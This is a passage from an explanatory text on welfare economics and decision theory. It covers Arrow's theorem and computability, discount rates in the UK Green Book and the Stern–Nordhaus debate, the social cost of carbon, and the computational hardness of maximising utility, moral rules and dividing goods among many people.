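Some of the loss comes from giving everyone the same thing. If half of users get a utility of 1 from one answer and 0 from another, and the other half the reverse, any single lottery between the answers gives an average of ½, while giving each user the answer they prefer gives an average of 1. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes a method that uses what is known about each user and achieves the same bound for every one of several overlapping groups. In a small test with people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. This only helps when people can choose separately, as with coffee, and not when they must share one choice, such as where a town builds its only library.

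### Infinite societies

Arrow's theorem applies to finite societies. Fishburn showed in 1970 that a society with infinitely many people can satisfy all of Arrow's conditions. The proof that there must be a dictator repeatedly splits a decisive group until one person is left, but with an infinite group the splitting can go on forever, leaving a smaller infinite group each time.

Fishburn's proof shows only that such rules exist for infinite societies, which economists sometimes use as models of very large ones. In general, no program can carry the rules out. The economist H. Reiju Mihara proved this in the 1990s for a society whose members are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. His standard is quite lenient, since a program only has to work out how society ranks any two options it is given (Livson and Prokopenko, 2025, *Recasting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as Gödelian Incomputability*).

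Eastaugh gives a simpler argument for a similar result. If there is no dictator, any group that leaves out only finitely many people is decisive. For any program Z, suppose person v prefers x to y if Z halts before step v, and otherwise prefers y to x. We can find out any one person's preference by running Z for a limited time. If Z halts, all but finitely many people prefer x, so society must prefer x. If Z never halts, everyone prefers y, so society must prefer y. A program that could compute society's preference in every such case would therefore solve the halting problem.

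Some infinite societies have computable rules without a dictator. One such case is when the rule only has to consider groups that can be described by a finite list, either of the people in the group or of the people left out. A program can then follow the group that leaves out finitely many people. In the harder case, the program can only check one person at a time, and no finite number of checks can show that Z will never halt.

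Eastaugh also uses reverse mathematics, which studies which axioms are needed to prove a theorem. Fishburn's theorem for societies whose members we can number is equivalent to an axiom that guarantees the existence of some uncomputable sets. Proving Arrow's theorem requires only a basic system of axioms that roughly corresponds to computable mathematics.

A finite society can still compute its rule. Three people can each rank three options in 13 ways, including ties, which gives 2,197 combinations, and a lookup table can store society's ranking for each one. Livson and Prokopenko describe Arrow's original theorem as a kind of incomputability, but they use the word in a special sense. They ask whether certain facts about an election can be recovered from its outcome alone, not whether a computer can calculate that outcome.

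A table would be far too large for a country of sixty million people, but a short program can count votes or calculate Harsanyi's weighted sum. For the sum, the program also needs a weight for each person.

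## How governments fill in the unknown parameters

Governments have no settled way of weighing people against each other, but they still have to decide whether to build railways and flood defences. They choose values for the missing numbers, publish them in official guidance and revise them from time to time. In Britain the guidance is the *Green Book*, the Treasury's manual for comparing the costs and benefits of public projects. Its users mostly work in money, so they need to know how much a pound is worth to a poor person compared with a rich one, and to someone in a hundred years compared with someone today.

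### The Ramsey rule

One formula can answer both questions if we give everyone the same utility function for consumption, c, which is what a person spends on goods and services in a year:

u(c) = c^(1−η) / (1 − η)

If η is 1, we use the logarithm of c instead. Economists call η the elasticity of marginal utility, and it determines how quickly extra money loses its value as a person gets richer. When her consumption doubles, an extra pound is worth half as much to her if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

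Social welfare is then the sum of everyone's utility in every year, with later utility given less weight. The weight falls at the rate δ, called the rate of pure time preference.

Suppose consumption per person grows at a rate of g. In t years, people will be richer by a factor of e^(gt), so an extra pound will add less to their utility by a factor of e^(−ηgt). That utility also counts for less, by a factor of e^(−δt). Multiplying the two factors shows that money loses value at a yearly rate of

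r = δ + ηg

This is the Ramsey rule, and r is the social discount rate. The rule goes back to a 1928 paper by Frank Ramsey, who had earlier suggested using gambles to measure utility. Ramsey thought δ should be 0, because he saw no good reason to value an enjoyment less just because it comes later. If δ is 0, a future pound is worth less than a present one only because future people will be richer. If they were going to be poorer, g would be negative and their pounds would be worth more than ours.

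The parameter η has several jobs in this framework:

| | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of her income a person would give up to avoid an even chance of halving or doubling it | None | 20% |
| Value of an extra £1 to someone with half your income | £2 | £4 |
| Value today of £1 in 100 years, if growth is 2% and δ is 0 | 14p | 2p |

Someone might reasonably want a different number in each row. A cautious investor, for example, may not care much about inequality. With a single number, raising η to give more weight to poor people today also gives less weight to everyone in the future, as long as we expect them to be richer than we are.

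### Stern and Nordhaus

The best-known dispute over these parameters is between two economists who studied climate change. Nicholas Stern, who led a review for the British government in 2006, recommended large and immediate cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus recommended starting slowly. Economists usually summarise their assumptions like this:

| | δ | η | g | r | Value today of a $1 million loss in 100 years |
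|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $247,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4,100 |

The values in the last column differ by a factor of 60. The difference in δ accounts for a factor of about 4, and the difference in ηg for about 15.

Stern chose δ on ethical grounds. He thought future people should count as much as we do, and set δ slightly above 0 only because there might not be any future people. Nordhaus wanted his parameters to match the returns people get on investments. At 5.5%, $4,100 invested now grows to $1 million in a century, so spending more than $4,100 now to prevent a $1 million loss then looks wasteful, because we could invest the money and leave our descendants better off. This is a good argument if somebody actually invests the money and leaves it to them. It is weaker as evidence of how much future people should count, because they have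 no part in setting today's interest rates.

Even if we accept the market rate, we can't work out δ and η from it alone. With growth of 2%, a rate of 5.5% fits Nordhaus's values, but it also fits a δ of 3.5% and an η of 1. If growth fell to 1%, Nordhaus's values would imply a discount rate of 3.5%, while the other pair would imply 4.5%.

Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, asked over 200 experts which rate they would recommend for long-term public projects. In the working-paper version, the average was 2.27% and the recommendations ranged from 0 to 10%. The $1 million loss would be worth $1 million today at 0% and about $45 at 10%. Yet more than three-quarters of the experts found a rate of 2% acceptable. Most of them didn't follow the simple Ramsey rule, so they agreed more about the rate than about how to derive it. Their agreement is useful to a government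 that needs a rate this year, but it doesn't show how to change the rate when growth changes.

### How Britain chose 3%

The Treasury used the Ramsey rule with a δ of 0.5%, an η of 1 and growth of 2%, and added 1% for catastrophic risk, for a total of 3.5%. In 2025 it commissioned two economists to review this rate. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, gave these values:

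| | Existing value | Plausible range | Recommended value |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ | 0.5% | 0 or 0.5% | 0.5% |
| η | 1 | 1 to 1.5 | 1.25 |
| g | 2% | 1% to 1.75% | 1.5% |
| Adjustment for rare disasters | 0% | −1% to 0% | −0.5% |

The adjustment for disasters is negative because the chance of a much poorer future gives us a reason to save more now. The recommended values give a rate of 0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% − 0.5% = 1.875%.

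The plausible ranges allow a much wider spread of rates, from 0% with the lowest value in every row to 3.125% with the highest. At 0%, a benefit of £1 million in a hundred years is worth £1 million today, but at 3.125% it is worth about £46,000. Freeman and Groom therefore didn't rely on the formula alone. They rounded its result to 2%, which was close to the return on inflation-linked government bonds and consistent with their own survey and much international guidance.

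They then added 1% for risk, because most public projects produce larger benefits when the economy is doing well and people need them less. Estimates of this addition based on theory were about 0.5%, and those based on financial markets were about 1.9%, so the 1% is partly a compromise. For projects that are most useful in a disaster, such as pandemic preparations, they recommended subtracting 0.5% instead, which gives a rate of 1.5%.

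In September 2026, as Parashuraman reported for Reuters, the Treasury announced that it would cut its main discount rate from 3.5% to 3%. The cut raises the present value of a £1 million benefit in thirty years from £356,000 to £412,000. At the 10% rate that the Treasury adopted in 1969, the same benefit would have been worth £57,000. Freeman and Groom point out that ministers usually set departments' budgets before choosing projects, so a lower rate moves money from projects whose benefits come soon to projects whose benefits come later, without increasing total spending.

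British guidance also uses lower rates for the distant future, because uncertainty about the rate matters more over longer periods. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. A benefit of £1 million in a hundred years is then worth either £368,000 or £6,700 today. The average is about £187,000, which is equivalent to using a constant rate of 1.7%, even though the average of the two rates is 3%. Over ten years, the equivalent rate would still be 2.8%. Freeman and Groom recommend reducing the 3% rate to 2.5% after 30 years and to 2.25% after 75. Beyond 125 years, they recommend that officials analyse the effects on welfare directly instead of using a standard rate, because small errors compound into enormous ones.

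### Weights for rich and poor

The *Green Book* also lets officials give more weight to benefits for poorer people. These distributional weights depend on the same kind of parameter:

weight = (reference income / person's income)^η

The 2026 edition uses an η of 1.3 here, although the Treasury's discount rate used an η of 1. An extra pound for someone with half the reference income therefore counts as about £2.46. Freeman and Groom recommend 1.25 for both purposes, which would reduce the figure to £2.38. They also found that departments apply the weights inconsistently.

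HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* lists estimates of η of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5. The 1.0 was an assumption in the 2003 edition. The 1.3 comes from the economist Richard Layard and colleagues, who used surveys in which people rated their own happiness. Suppose that people who earn £40,000 rate their lives 0.5 points higher than people who earn £20,000, and people who earn £80,000 rate theirs another 0.4 points higher. With the utility function above, each doubling of income should add 2^(1−η) times as much as the last one. Here that ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so η is about 1.3. The calculation only works if a point means the same amount of happiness for everyone and at every level of the scale, which the survey can't show.

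Another method uses income tax. It assumes that legislators want everyone to give up the same amount of utility. With the same utility function, this implies that

η = ln(1 − marginal tax rate) / ln(1 − average tax rate)

For someone who pays 20% of her income in tax and 30% on her last pound of income, η is about 1.6. If everyone paid the same share of their income in tax, η would be 1. These estimates assume that legislators aimed at equal sacrifice, which they may never have done.

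Economists can also infer the weights themselves, called inverse-optimum weights, from existing taxes and benefits by assuming that the government has already struck the balance it wants between rich and poor. Suppose a tax rise that costs high earners £1 brings in only 60p, because some of them work less or find ways to avoid it, and that making low earners £1 better off costs the government £1.20, because some of them work less. Then taking £1 from high earners makes low earners 50p better off. If the government wants neither more redistribution nor less, it must value 50p for a low earner as much as £1 for a high earner, so the low earner's weight is twice the high earner's.

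If the high earners have four times the income of the low earners, this implies an η of 0.5, well below the Treasury's value. The result depends heavily on how people respond to tax. If the tax rise brought in 90p instead of 60p, the low earner's weight would be only about 1.3 times as large.

A bigger problem is that tax systems reflect lobbying, old compromises and mistakes as well as the government's values. We can't infer those values from taxes without assuming how well the government pursues them. If we then use the inferred weights to advise the same government, we are telling it to keep doing what it does now.

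The weights have a more modest use that avoids this problem. In the example, the tax system can turn £1 from high earners into 50p for low earners. A project that costs high earners £1 and gives low earners 40p is wasteful, because taxes could give them 50p for the same £1. A project that gives them 60p is a cheaper way to help them than taxes. This comparison requires good estimates of how people respond to taxes, but no judgement about what a low earner's pound is worth.

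### The social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the total damage, in today's money, from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. The economist Maureen Cropper, whose review of the US Environmental Protection Agency's estimate appears in EPA (2023), divides the calculation into four steps:

1. Project population, income and emissions, with probabilities for different paths.
2. Work out how the emissions will change the climate.
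3. Estimate the net damage from those changes.
4. Discount the damage to the present.

The last step, discounting, has a large effect. Cost of Carbon's *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases* lists the agency's final figures for a ton emitted in 2020 as $120 at a discount rate of 2.5%, $190 at 2% and $340 at 1.5%. Lowering the rate by one percentage point therefore nearly triples the value. The agency chose $190 as its central figure, although EPA (2024) acknowledged that the estimates still left out many kinds of damage.

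Earlier official figures varied even more. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases*, a 2019 rule under the first Trump administration used values from $1 (at a 7% discount rate) to $8 (at 3%). Global ELR's *EPA Releases Updated Elevated Estimates for the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2024) reports that the Biden administration returned to $51 at 3% in 2021. The $8 and $51 figures came from similar models with the same discount rate. Most of the difference seems to come from a value judgment about whose losses to count, since the lower figure included only damage within the United States and so gave everyone else a weight of zero.

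In 2025 the US federal government largely stopped putting a money value on climate damage. In May, Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies to do so only where a law plainly required it. His memo, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"* (2025), repeats President Trump's complaint that the calculation has logical flaws and "a poor basis in empirical science". Clark expected agencies to need such calculations in "few to none" of their decisions, according to Argus Media's *White House ends use of carbon cost* (2025).

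Officials don't know whether the right value for climate damage is $120 or $340 a ton. That is a poor reason to leave it out when they add up a rule's costs and benefits, because doing so gives the same total as valuing it at $0.

### What measurement can settle

Most of these parameters are partly factual and partly moral:

| Parameter | What measurement can narrow | What remains a moral choice |
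|---|---|---|
| δ | The chance that nobody will be there to benefit | How much less people count because they live later |
| η | How quickly extra income stops improving people's lives, and how much risk they accept | How much extra priority to give people who are worse off |
| g | Past growth and the likelihood of future disasters | Whether to follow the average person or the typical one |
| Climate damage | Effects of warming on crops, homes and death rates | How to value the deaths, and whether to count harm abroad |

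Choosing δ is the clearest example of a moral choice. Freeman and Groom consider only two values plausible, because δ depends on what we mean by welfare. Some economists think that δ should be 0 and that we should discuss fairness between generations separately. Others would let it reflect the public's actual preferences, although there are few good estimates of those. Better surveys wouldn't settle which view is right.

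The growth rate, by contrast, can be estimated from data. The Treasury's 2% was the average for 1949 to 1999, and newer data were enough to justify a lower rate without any change in moral views.

### Deciding without the exact number

An official who can't determine a parameter can check whether it matters. Sensitivity analysis repeats a calculation with different values to see whether the decision changes. Suppose one climate rule would cost $100 for each ton it prevents, and another would cost $150. With the agency's three values, their net benefits per ton are:

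| Discount rate | Damage avoided | Net benefit of the $100 rule | Net benefit of the $150 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $120 | $20 | −$30 |
| 2% | $190 | $90 | $40 |
| 1.5% | $340 | $240 | $190 |

The $100 rule is worth adopting at all three rates, so the official can approve it without knowing which rate is right. The $150 rule passes at 2% but fails at 2.5%. The result for the $100 rule holds only for these three rates. At $8 a ton, both rules would fail.

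We can also calculate the value of information, which here is how much it would be worth to learn the right rate before deciding. The program for prenatal testing used this kind of calculation to choose its questions. If the three rates are equally likely, the $150 rule has an average net benefit of about $67 a ton, so the official should adopt it. If she could learn the rate first, she would reject the rule only if the rate was 2.5%, avoiding a loss of $30 a ton. There is a one in three chance of that, so the information is worth $10 a ton, or $100 million for a rule that prevents ten million tons. The information is worth nothing for the $100 rule, because she would adopt that rule at any of the three rates.

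This calculation assumes that the official is uncertain about a fact, such as future growth, which research may help to establish. If the official is instead unsure how much future people should count, no study will reveal the answer, and treating the three rates as equally likely divides influence between moral views.

Some decision rules avoid probabilities altogether. One is to choose the option with the best worst case. Rejecting the $150 rule guarantees a result of $0, while adopting it could lose $30 a ton, so the official should reject it. Another is to minimise the largest possible regret, as the flat-buyer's program did. The official's largest possible regret is $30 a ton if she adopts the rule and $190 if she rejects it, so she should adopt it. Both decision rules are meant to be robust to ignorance, but here they lead to opposite choices. An official who uses them to avoid choosing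 a discount rate must still choose how cautious to be.

The British government has also had a disagreement about how to present this kind of uncertainty. The *Green Book* of February 2026 introduced an additional test of how projects fare at a different discount rate, according to the Department for Transport's *Forthcoming change* (2026). Four months later, Freeman and Groom recommended abolishing all such tests. They argue that a present value should be a single number that reflects the Treasury's best view of social welfare. This argument has some merit, since a department with several rates could emphasise the one that favours its project. For projects that affect later generations, they want officials to report the undiscounted benefits year by year, so that ministers can discuss fairness separately. But ministers would still have to work out for themselves whether a lower δ would change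 the decision.

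## How long it takes to find the best option

Suppose a council has settled every parameter in its utility function, including the discount rate and the weights for rich and poor. A computer can immediately calculate the utility of any package of projects, but the council still has to find the best one.

With 60 projects to accept or reject, there are 2⁶⁰ packages, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. A computer that evaluated a billion packages a second would need about 36 years to check them all. If utility is additively separable, so that no project changes the value of another, the council can compare accepting and rejecting each project separately, which takes only 120 evaluations.

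A faster computer doesn't help much. One a thousand times as fast would finish in about 13 days, but with ten more projects it would again need 37 years.

### Polynomial time and P ≠ NP

Computer scientists describe a method's speed by how its running time grows with the size of the problem. A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, such as n² or n³. At a billion steps a second, the difference between polynomial and exponential growth looks like this:

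| Decisions (n) | n³ steps | 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.008 milliseconds | 1 millisecond |
| 40 | 0.06 milliseconds | 18 minutes |
| 60 | 0.2 milliseconds | 36 years |
| 80 | 0.5 milliseconds | 38 million years |

A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time. This is a rough test of what is practical. If n is the number of decisions, an exponential-time algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps needs only 1,024 steps for ten decisions, while a polynomial-time algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps needs 10¹⁰⁰, which is too many to run.

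Some problems have solutions that are easy to check but seem hard to find. The council can check whether a package has a utility of at least 500 with a single evaluation, but finding such a package may take much longer. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. NP-hard problems, such as finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers, are at least as hard as any problem in NP.

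Nobody has proved that P and NP are different, so a proof that a problem is NP-hard doesn't prove that it is intractable. But researchers have found hundreds of problems, many of them important in industry, for which a fast method would imply that P = NP, and nobody has found a fast method for any of them. *Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2021) cites a 2018 poll in which 88% of theoretical computer scientists said they believed P ≠ NP.

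### Why a cautious investor has a hard problem

Camara asks which utility functions a person could maximise in polynomial time. In the model, the person makes n decisions. Each is a choice among a few lotteries, and its outcome is a number, such as the income from an asset or the amount of a good. The lotteries can depend on the same events, so one asset may pay out exactly when another doesn't.

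She can combine the options without having to stay within a budget, which makes her problem easier than most real ones. With n decisions and k options for each, there are kⁿ combinations, but the list of options has only n × k entries. Her choices are tractable if an algorithm can make them for every such list in time that grows at most polynomially with the list's length. The algorithm must also be able to choose between any two complete lotteries, which ensures that her choices reveal a utility function if she has one.

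The first theorem is about symmetric utility functions, whose value stays the same if the outcomes of different decisions are swapped. For example, an investor with a symmetric utility function is equally happy with £10 from one asset and £20 from another, or the reverse. Camara proves that, if P ≠ NP, a person with a symmetric utility function can maximise its expected value in polynomial time only if the function is additively separable.

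This is a severe restriction. Suppose the investor cares only about her total income, so that

u(x) = f(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)

This function is additively separable only if f is a straight line, meaning she is indifferent to risk. If she dislikes risk even slightly, no polynomial-time method will find her best portfolio in every case.

Camara's proof turns NP-hard puzzles about logical statements into lists of assets. Another NP-hard puzzle illustrates the idea for an investor who dislikes risk. In this puzzle, a host divides guests between two rooms and wants to separate as many feuding pairs as possible.

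1. For each guest, let the investor choose between a "left" asset and a "right" asset.
2. For each feuding pair, invent two equally likely events. In the first, the left assets for those two guests pay £1 each. In the second, their right assets do. No other assets pay anything in these events.
3. If she chooses left for one of the two guests and right for the other, she gets £1 in both events. If she chooses the same side for both guests, she gets £2 in one event and nothing in the other.
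4. She dislikes risk, so she prefers £1 in both events. Her best portfolio is therefore the one that separates the most pairs.

A fast method for choosing her portfolio would also solve the host's problem. An investor who is indifferent to risk does not have this difficulty, because she gets £2 in total from each pair of events whichever assets she chooses. She can pick each asset by its average return and ignore the others.

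The same problem affects companies. *High-Dimensional Decision Theory* (Camara, 2020) considers an insurer that must accept or reject a contract from each client, where the payments all depend on something like the severity of next summer's wildfires. If the insurer's utility is the logarithm of the sum of a fixed amount and its total income from the contracts, finding the best set of contracts is NP-hard. The insurer has enough money to accept any set, so the problem is hard only because the value of each contract depends on which others it accepts.

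### Making each decision separately

Someone with an additively separable utility function can make each decision as if the others didn't exist, which economists call narrow bracketing. Other people may do worse if they bracket narrowly. Suppose one coin toss decides both whether a person gets an apple and whether she gets an orange, and she chooses which side wins each fruit. She can eat only one fruit before the other spoils. If she chooses heads for the apple and tails for the orange, she always has something to eat. If she makes the two choices separately, heads and tails look equally good each time, so she may choose heads for both and go hungry half the time.

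*Revealing choice bracketing* (Ellis and Freeman, 2024) reports experiments on investing, shopping and sharing money in which 40–43% of subjects behaved consistently with narrow bracketing, and only 0–16% consistently with considering all their choices together. This fits the prediction that people separate their decisions, but it is weak evidence for Camara's explanation. The theorem describes what happens as the number of decisions grows without limit, and a laboratory session can include relatively few. People may also bracket narrowly even when they have plenty of time to consider everything together.

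### Allowing some decisions to interact

Most people's decisions aren't symmetric. In one of Camara's examples, a person chooses a city and then decides whether to buy each of many products. Snow boots are more useful to her in Chicago, and petrol is more useful in Los Angeles. But once she has chosen the city, the products don't affect each other's value.

Her utility function is easy to maximise even though it isn't additively separable. With two cities and 59 products, she can use 236 evaluations to find the best decision about each product in each city, and then compare the two cities. Checking every combination would take 2⁶⁰ evaluations.

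Camara describes how much interaction is too much by drawing a dot for each decision and a line between any two that interact. Two decisions interact if we can't write the utility function as a sum of two parts, each of which ignores one of them. We can simplify the drawing by deleting dots or by merging dots that have a line between them. The Hadwiger number is the size of the largest group we can produce this way in which every dot has a line to every other. It is 2 for the city and the products, however many products there are, and 3 for a shopper who considers cereal, milk and jam together but decides on napkins separately.

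Merging is allowed because decisions can affect each other indirectly. If a career affects the choice of city, and the city affects the choice of school, then the career can affect the choice of school too.

Camara calls a utility function Hadwiger separable if its Hadwiger number grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions. With 1,000 decisions, a group of about ten would be manageable, because ten yes-or-no decisions have only 1,024 combinations. The second theorem shows that a person can maximise expected utility in polynomial time only if her utility function is Hadwiger separable. The earlier result is a special case of this theorem. In a symmetric function, either all decisions interact or none do, so the Hadwiger number is as large as possible unless the function is additively separable.

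The second theorem also covers a person who may use a cheat sheet, prepared after she learns how many decisions she will face but before she sees the options. It needs a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, as does a third result discussed below:

| Result | Conjecture it needs |
|---|---|
| A tractable symmetric function is additively separable | P ≠ NP |
| Any tractable function is Hadwiger separable | Even with a cheat sheet of polynomial length, some problems in NP take close to exponential time |
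| Tractable choices that satisfy the axioms can be very bad | Even with such a cheat sheet, some problems in NP take more than polynomial time |

Camara also argues for the converse of the second theorem, that with a suitable cheat sheet a fast method exists for every Hadwiger-separable function whose values are easy to compute. This claim seems too strong. In the earlier example of posting as few guards as possible in a museum so that every corridor has one at one or both ends, only neighbouring junctions interact. If the museum has a single floor and its corridors meet only at junctions, the Hadwiger number is at most 4, however large the museum is, but the problem is still NP-hard. Older methods for working through decisions in sequence rely on a stricter condition, low treewidth, which large museums of this kind can violate. Hadwiger separability is therefore probably necessary for fast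 maximisation but not enough to guarantee it.

### What a record of choices can show

In 2011, Federico Echenique, Daniel Golovin and Adam Wierman reached an apparently opposite conclusion about shoppers with a budget. As Camara reports, they proved that if any utility function explains a finite record of purchases, then so does one that is easy to maximise. By this standard, computational limits don't rule out any finite record of purchases that a utility function could explain.

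For goods that people can buy in any quantity, such as rice and oil, we can explain any consistent record of purchases with a utility function that computers can maximise quickly. To build it, we choose a formula for each purchase that rises in a straight line with the quantity of each good, and set the utility of a bundle to the lowest value that any of the formulas gives.

The two results are compatible because Camara considers what a person would choose from every possible menu, while Echenique and colleagues consider the choices she has already made. Although memorised answers don't help with a new menu, a program could use them to make the best choice from every menu on a finite list. No finite record of consistent purchases can therefore show that a shopper's utility function is intractable, just as Richter and Wong found that no such record can show it to be uncomputable.

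### Choosing well and choosing consistently

If a person can't always find her best option, she can still look for a good one. Camara's third main result is that she may then have to give up the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

Suppose an investor's utility is the square root of her total income, and she has to make 100 decisions. There are 102 equally likely events. For each decision she can take an asset that pays £1 in either of the last two events, or one that pays £1 only in one other event, which is different for each decision. The first kind has twice the average return, so an investor with an additively separable function that increases with income chooses it every time. If she does the same, she gets £100 in two of the events and nothing in the others, so her expected utility is 2 × 10/102, or about 0.20.

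A greedy method does much better. It takes the decisions in order and makes the best choice for each, given the choices already made and assuming that later decisions will bring in nothing. Here it chooses the first kind of asset once. A second one would add to her income only in events where she already has £1, so the method chooses the other kind from then on. She gets £1 in 101 of the 102 events, for an expected utility of about 0.99, which is the best possible.

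The separable investor gets about 20% of the best possible utility with 100 decisions and 2% with 10,000. Camara proves that if anyone with this objective makes tractable choices that satisfy the axioms, the share she is guaranteed also falls towards zero as the number of decisions grows. Her choices must reveal a Hadwiger-separable utility function, which leaves a large group of decisions that don't interact, and we can construct the same problem for her within that group.

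The greedy method always gets at least half of the best possible utility if more income is never worse and extra income adds less the more she already has. But its choices don't fit any continuous utility function, because it gives earlier decisions absolute priority over later ones, as the person in an earlier example did with health over money. Other methods violate the axioms in other ways, such as by making some choices at random. If only the highest payment matters, one such method can guarantee about 63% of the best possible utility.

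So a person with this objective can't have a fast method, choices that satisfy the axioms and a guaranteed share of the best payoff all at once. Camara calls this a trilemma. A person who already has a fast method that satisfies the axioms can also run the greedy method and take the better result. They never do worse than with the first method alone, and sometimes do much better, but an observer who expected them to follow the axioms would call them irrational.

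This is a good argument against treating the axioms as a test of rationality for people with limited time. But the percentages depend on where we put zero, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not fix. Camara sets the utility of no income at zero. If we added 100 to every utility, the investor with a utility of 0.20 would have 100.20 out of a possible 100.99, or more than 99%, with the same portfolio.

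### Moral problems

Someone who wants to do whatever has the best consequences also has to search through combinations. Suppose an oracle could tell her exactly how good the outcome of any plan would be. The number of questions she would need to ask depends on what her plans can include:

| Plans she considers | 10 possible actions | 20 possible actions |
|---|---|---|
| One action | 10 | 20 |
| One or two actions, in any order | 55 | 210 |
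| Any number of actions, in any order | 1,023 | 1,048,575 |
| Any number of actions, where order matters | 9,864,100 | 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

If she knows nothing about how the actions combine, she can't skip any of these questions, because a plan she leaves out might be the best. Usually she does know something. For example, giving to a flood appeal probably doesn't change the value of visiting a sick friend, so she can consider the two separately.

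Without an oracle, she also has to predict the consequences. The probability of a runaway tram, for example, may depend on how many operators are at work and how stressed they are, which may depend on the weather and on whether it is a public holiday. Researchers can represent such facts as a network in which the probability of each fact depends on certain others. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating exact probabilities in these networks is NP-hard in general, and Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating them is too. The calculation is easy if the facts form a chain in which each one depends only on the one before.

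Planning a series of actions is harder still when she can observe only part of the situation. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that, for a fixed number of steps, this problem is among the hardest that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Such problems are at least as hard as any in NP, and probably harder. If the number of steps has no limit, no algorithm can find the best plan in every case.

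A company trying to maximise its profits would face the same problems of combination and prediction, so they are not specific to morality. But the company can often stop searching once it finds a plan that is profitable enough, while someone who thinks she must do the best she can has no such stopping point.

#### Whether rules are easier

Moral rules that forbid certain acts whatever their consequences look much easier to apply. In 2020, Felix Lindner and colleagues compared how hard it is to decide whether a plan is morally permissible under different principles. When the principle concerns only whether the acts themselves are wrong, the time needed grows in proportion to the size of the problem. Under utilitarianism, the decision is as hard as planning with partial information over a fixed number of steps. Principles about avoiding harm are between the two in difficulty, and applying them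 is about as hard as proving that an NP-hard puzzle has no solution.

There is some evidence that people find rules easier too. In an experiment published in 2008, Joshua Greene and colleagues gave people a second mental task while they judged moral dilemmas. The second task slowed their utilitarian judgements but not their other ones. This is consistent with the results about computers, though it doesn't show how well people could make either kind of judgement in a much larger problem.

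The comparison favours rules partly because somebody has already decided which acts are wrong. A driver can mostly follow "do not harm others" by avoiding collisions. A teacher has no short list of acts to avoid, because almost anything she says to a class might harm a child in some circumstances. To follow the rule, she has to predict the consequences of what she says, which is the same problem as in the runaway tram case.

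The Golden Rule, to treat others as one would like to be treated, has a similar difficulty. If someone checks ten possible actions against twenty of her own preferences, she needs 200 comparisons. This is quick, but a judge using this method could conclude that he shouldn't send anyone to prison, since he wouldn't want to go himself. Checking the actions against twenty preferences of each of a thousand other people takes 200,000 comparisons, which is still easy for a computer, but finding out what those people prefer is hard.

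Simple rules can save a society's members a lot of calculation, but choosing the rules can also be hard. Suppose we want a set of rules that nobody could gain by being the only one to break, and among all such sets we want the one with the highest total payoff. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel showed in 1989 that a version of this problem is NP-hard, even for two people.

### Dividing goods among many people

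If ten people have to share 60 different goods, there are 10⁶⁰ ways to divide them. When everyone's utility is additively separable, we can find the highest total utility by giving each good to the person who values it most. This requires only 600 numbers, one for each person and good, and an exchange rate between people's utilities.

The problem becomes NP-hard when people want goods in combination, such as a tractor with a trailer. To see why, suppose the museum rents out its corridors. A café owner at each junction wants all the corridors that meet there. Her utility is 1 if she gets them all and 0 otherwise.

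Two owners can both get what they want only if no corridor connects their junctions, so at least one owner misses out at the end of every corridor. The museum could therefore cover every corridor by posting guards at the junctions of the owners who miss out. Satisfying the most owners means the fewest miss out, so a fast way to maximise total utility would also be a fast way to find the smallest number of guards the museum needs.

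The difficulty also depends on the social welfare function. Suppose Ana values each good as much as Ben does, and each person's utility is the sum of the values of the goods they receive. The utilitarian total is then the same however they divide the goods. But if we want the worse-off person to have as much as possible, we have to divide the total value as evenly as we can, which is NP-hard. A council could therefore find it easy to maximise one moral theory's measure of welfare and hard to maximise another's, even with the same data.

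#### How much people would have to say

The café owners could describe their wishes briefly, but other people might have a separate utility for every possible bundle of goods, and 60 goods make more than 10¹⁸ bundles. Clever questions made most of the numbers unnecessary for the patients and flat-buyers, but in the worst case they don't do so here, even if everyone has unlimited computing power.

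Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing 40 goods. Each gets a utility of 0 from fewer than 20 goods and 1 from more than 20. With exactly 20, the utility is 0 for some bundles and 1 for others, in any pattern. There are about 138 billion such bundles. We want to know whether some division gives both people a utility of 1.

1. Imagine first that Ben is Ana's mirror image, so that he gets 1 from a bundle exactly when she would get 0 from the remaining goods. Every division then gives a total of 1, and the answer is no.
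2. Now take two different patterns for Ana, each with its own mirror image for Ben, and suppose both pairs have exactly the same conversation before they reach the answer.
3. If we swap the two Bens, the conversation stays the same, because each person's messages depend only on their own utilities and on what they have heard so far.
4. But after the swap, at least one pair could divide the goods so that both people get 1. That pair would still answer no, which is wrong.

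A method that always gives the right answer therefore needs a different conversation for every pattern, so some conversations must contain at least 138 billion yes-or-no messages. At one message a second, that would take more than 4,000 years. The minimum number of messages grows exponentially with the number of goods. This argument doesn't depend on P ≠ NP or any other conjecture.

Few people have preferences like these, since nobody could remember 138 billion unrelated facts about what they like. Real preferences presumably have some shorter description. The result shows that a method for dividing goods has to use such descriptions, and that no method can be both quick and correct for every possible set of preferences.

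### Whether the hard cases matter

All these results are about the worst case. A method that fails on one menu in a million does not count as tractable, although a person might never face that menu.

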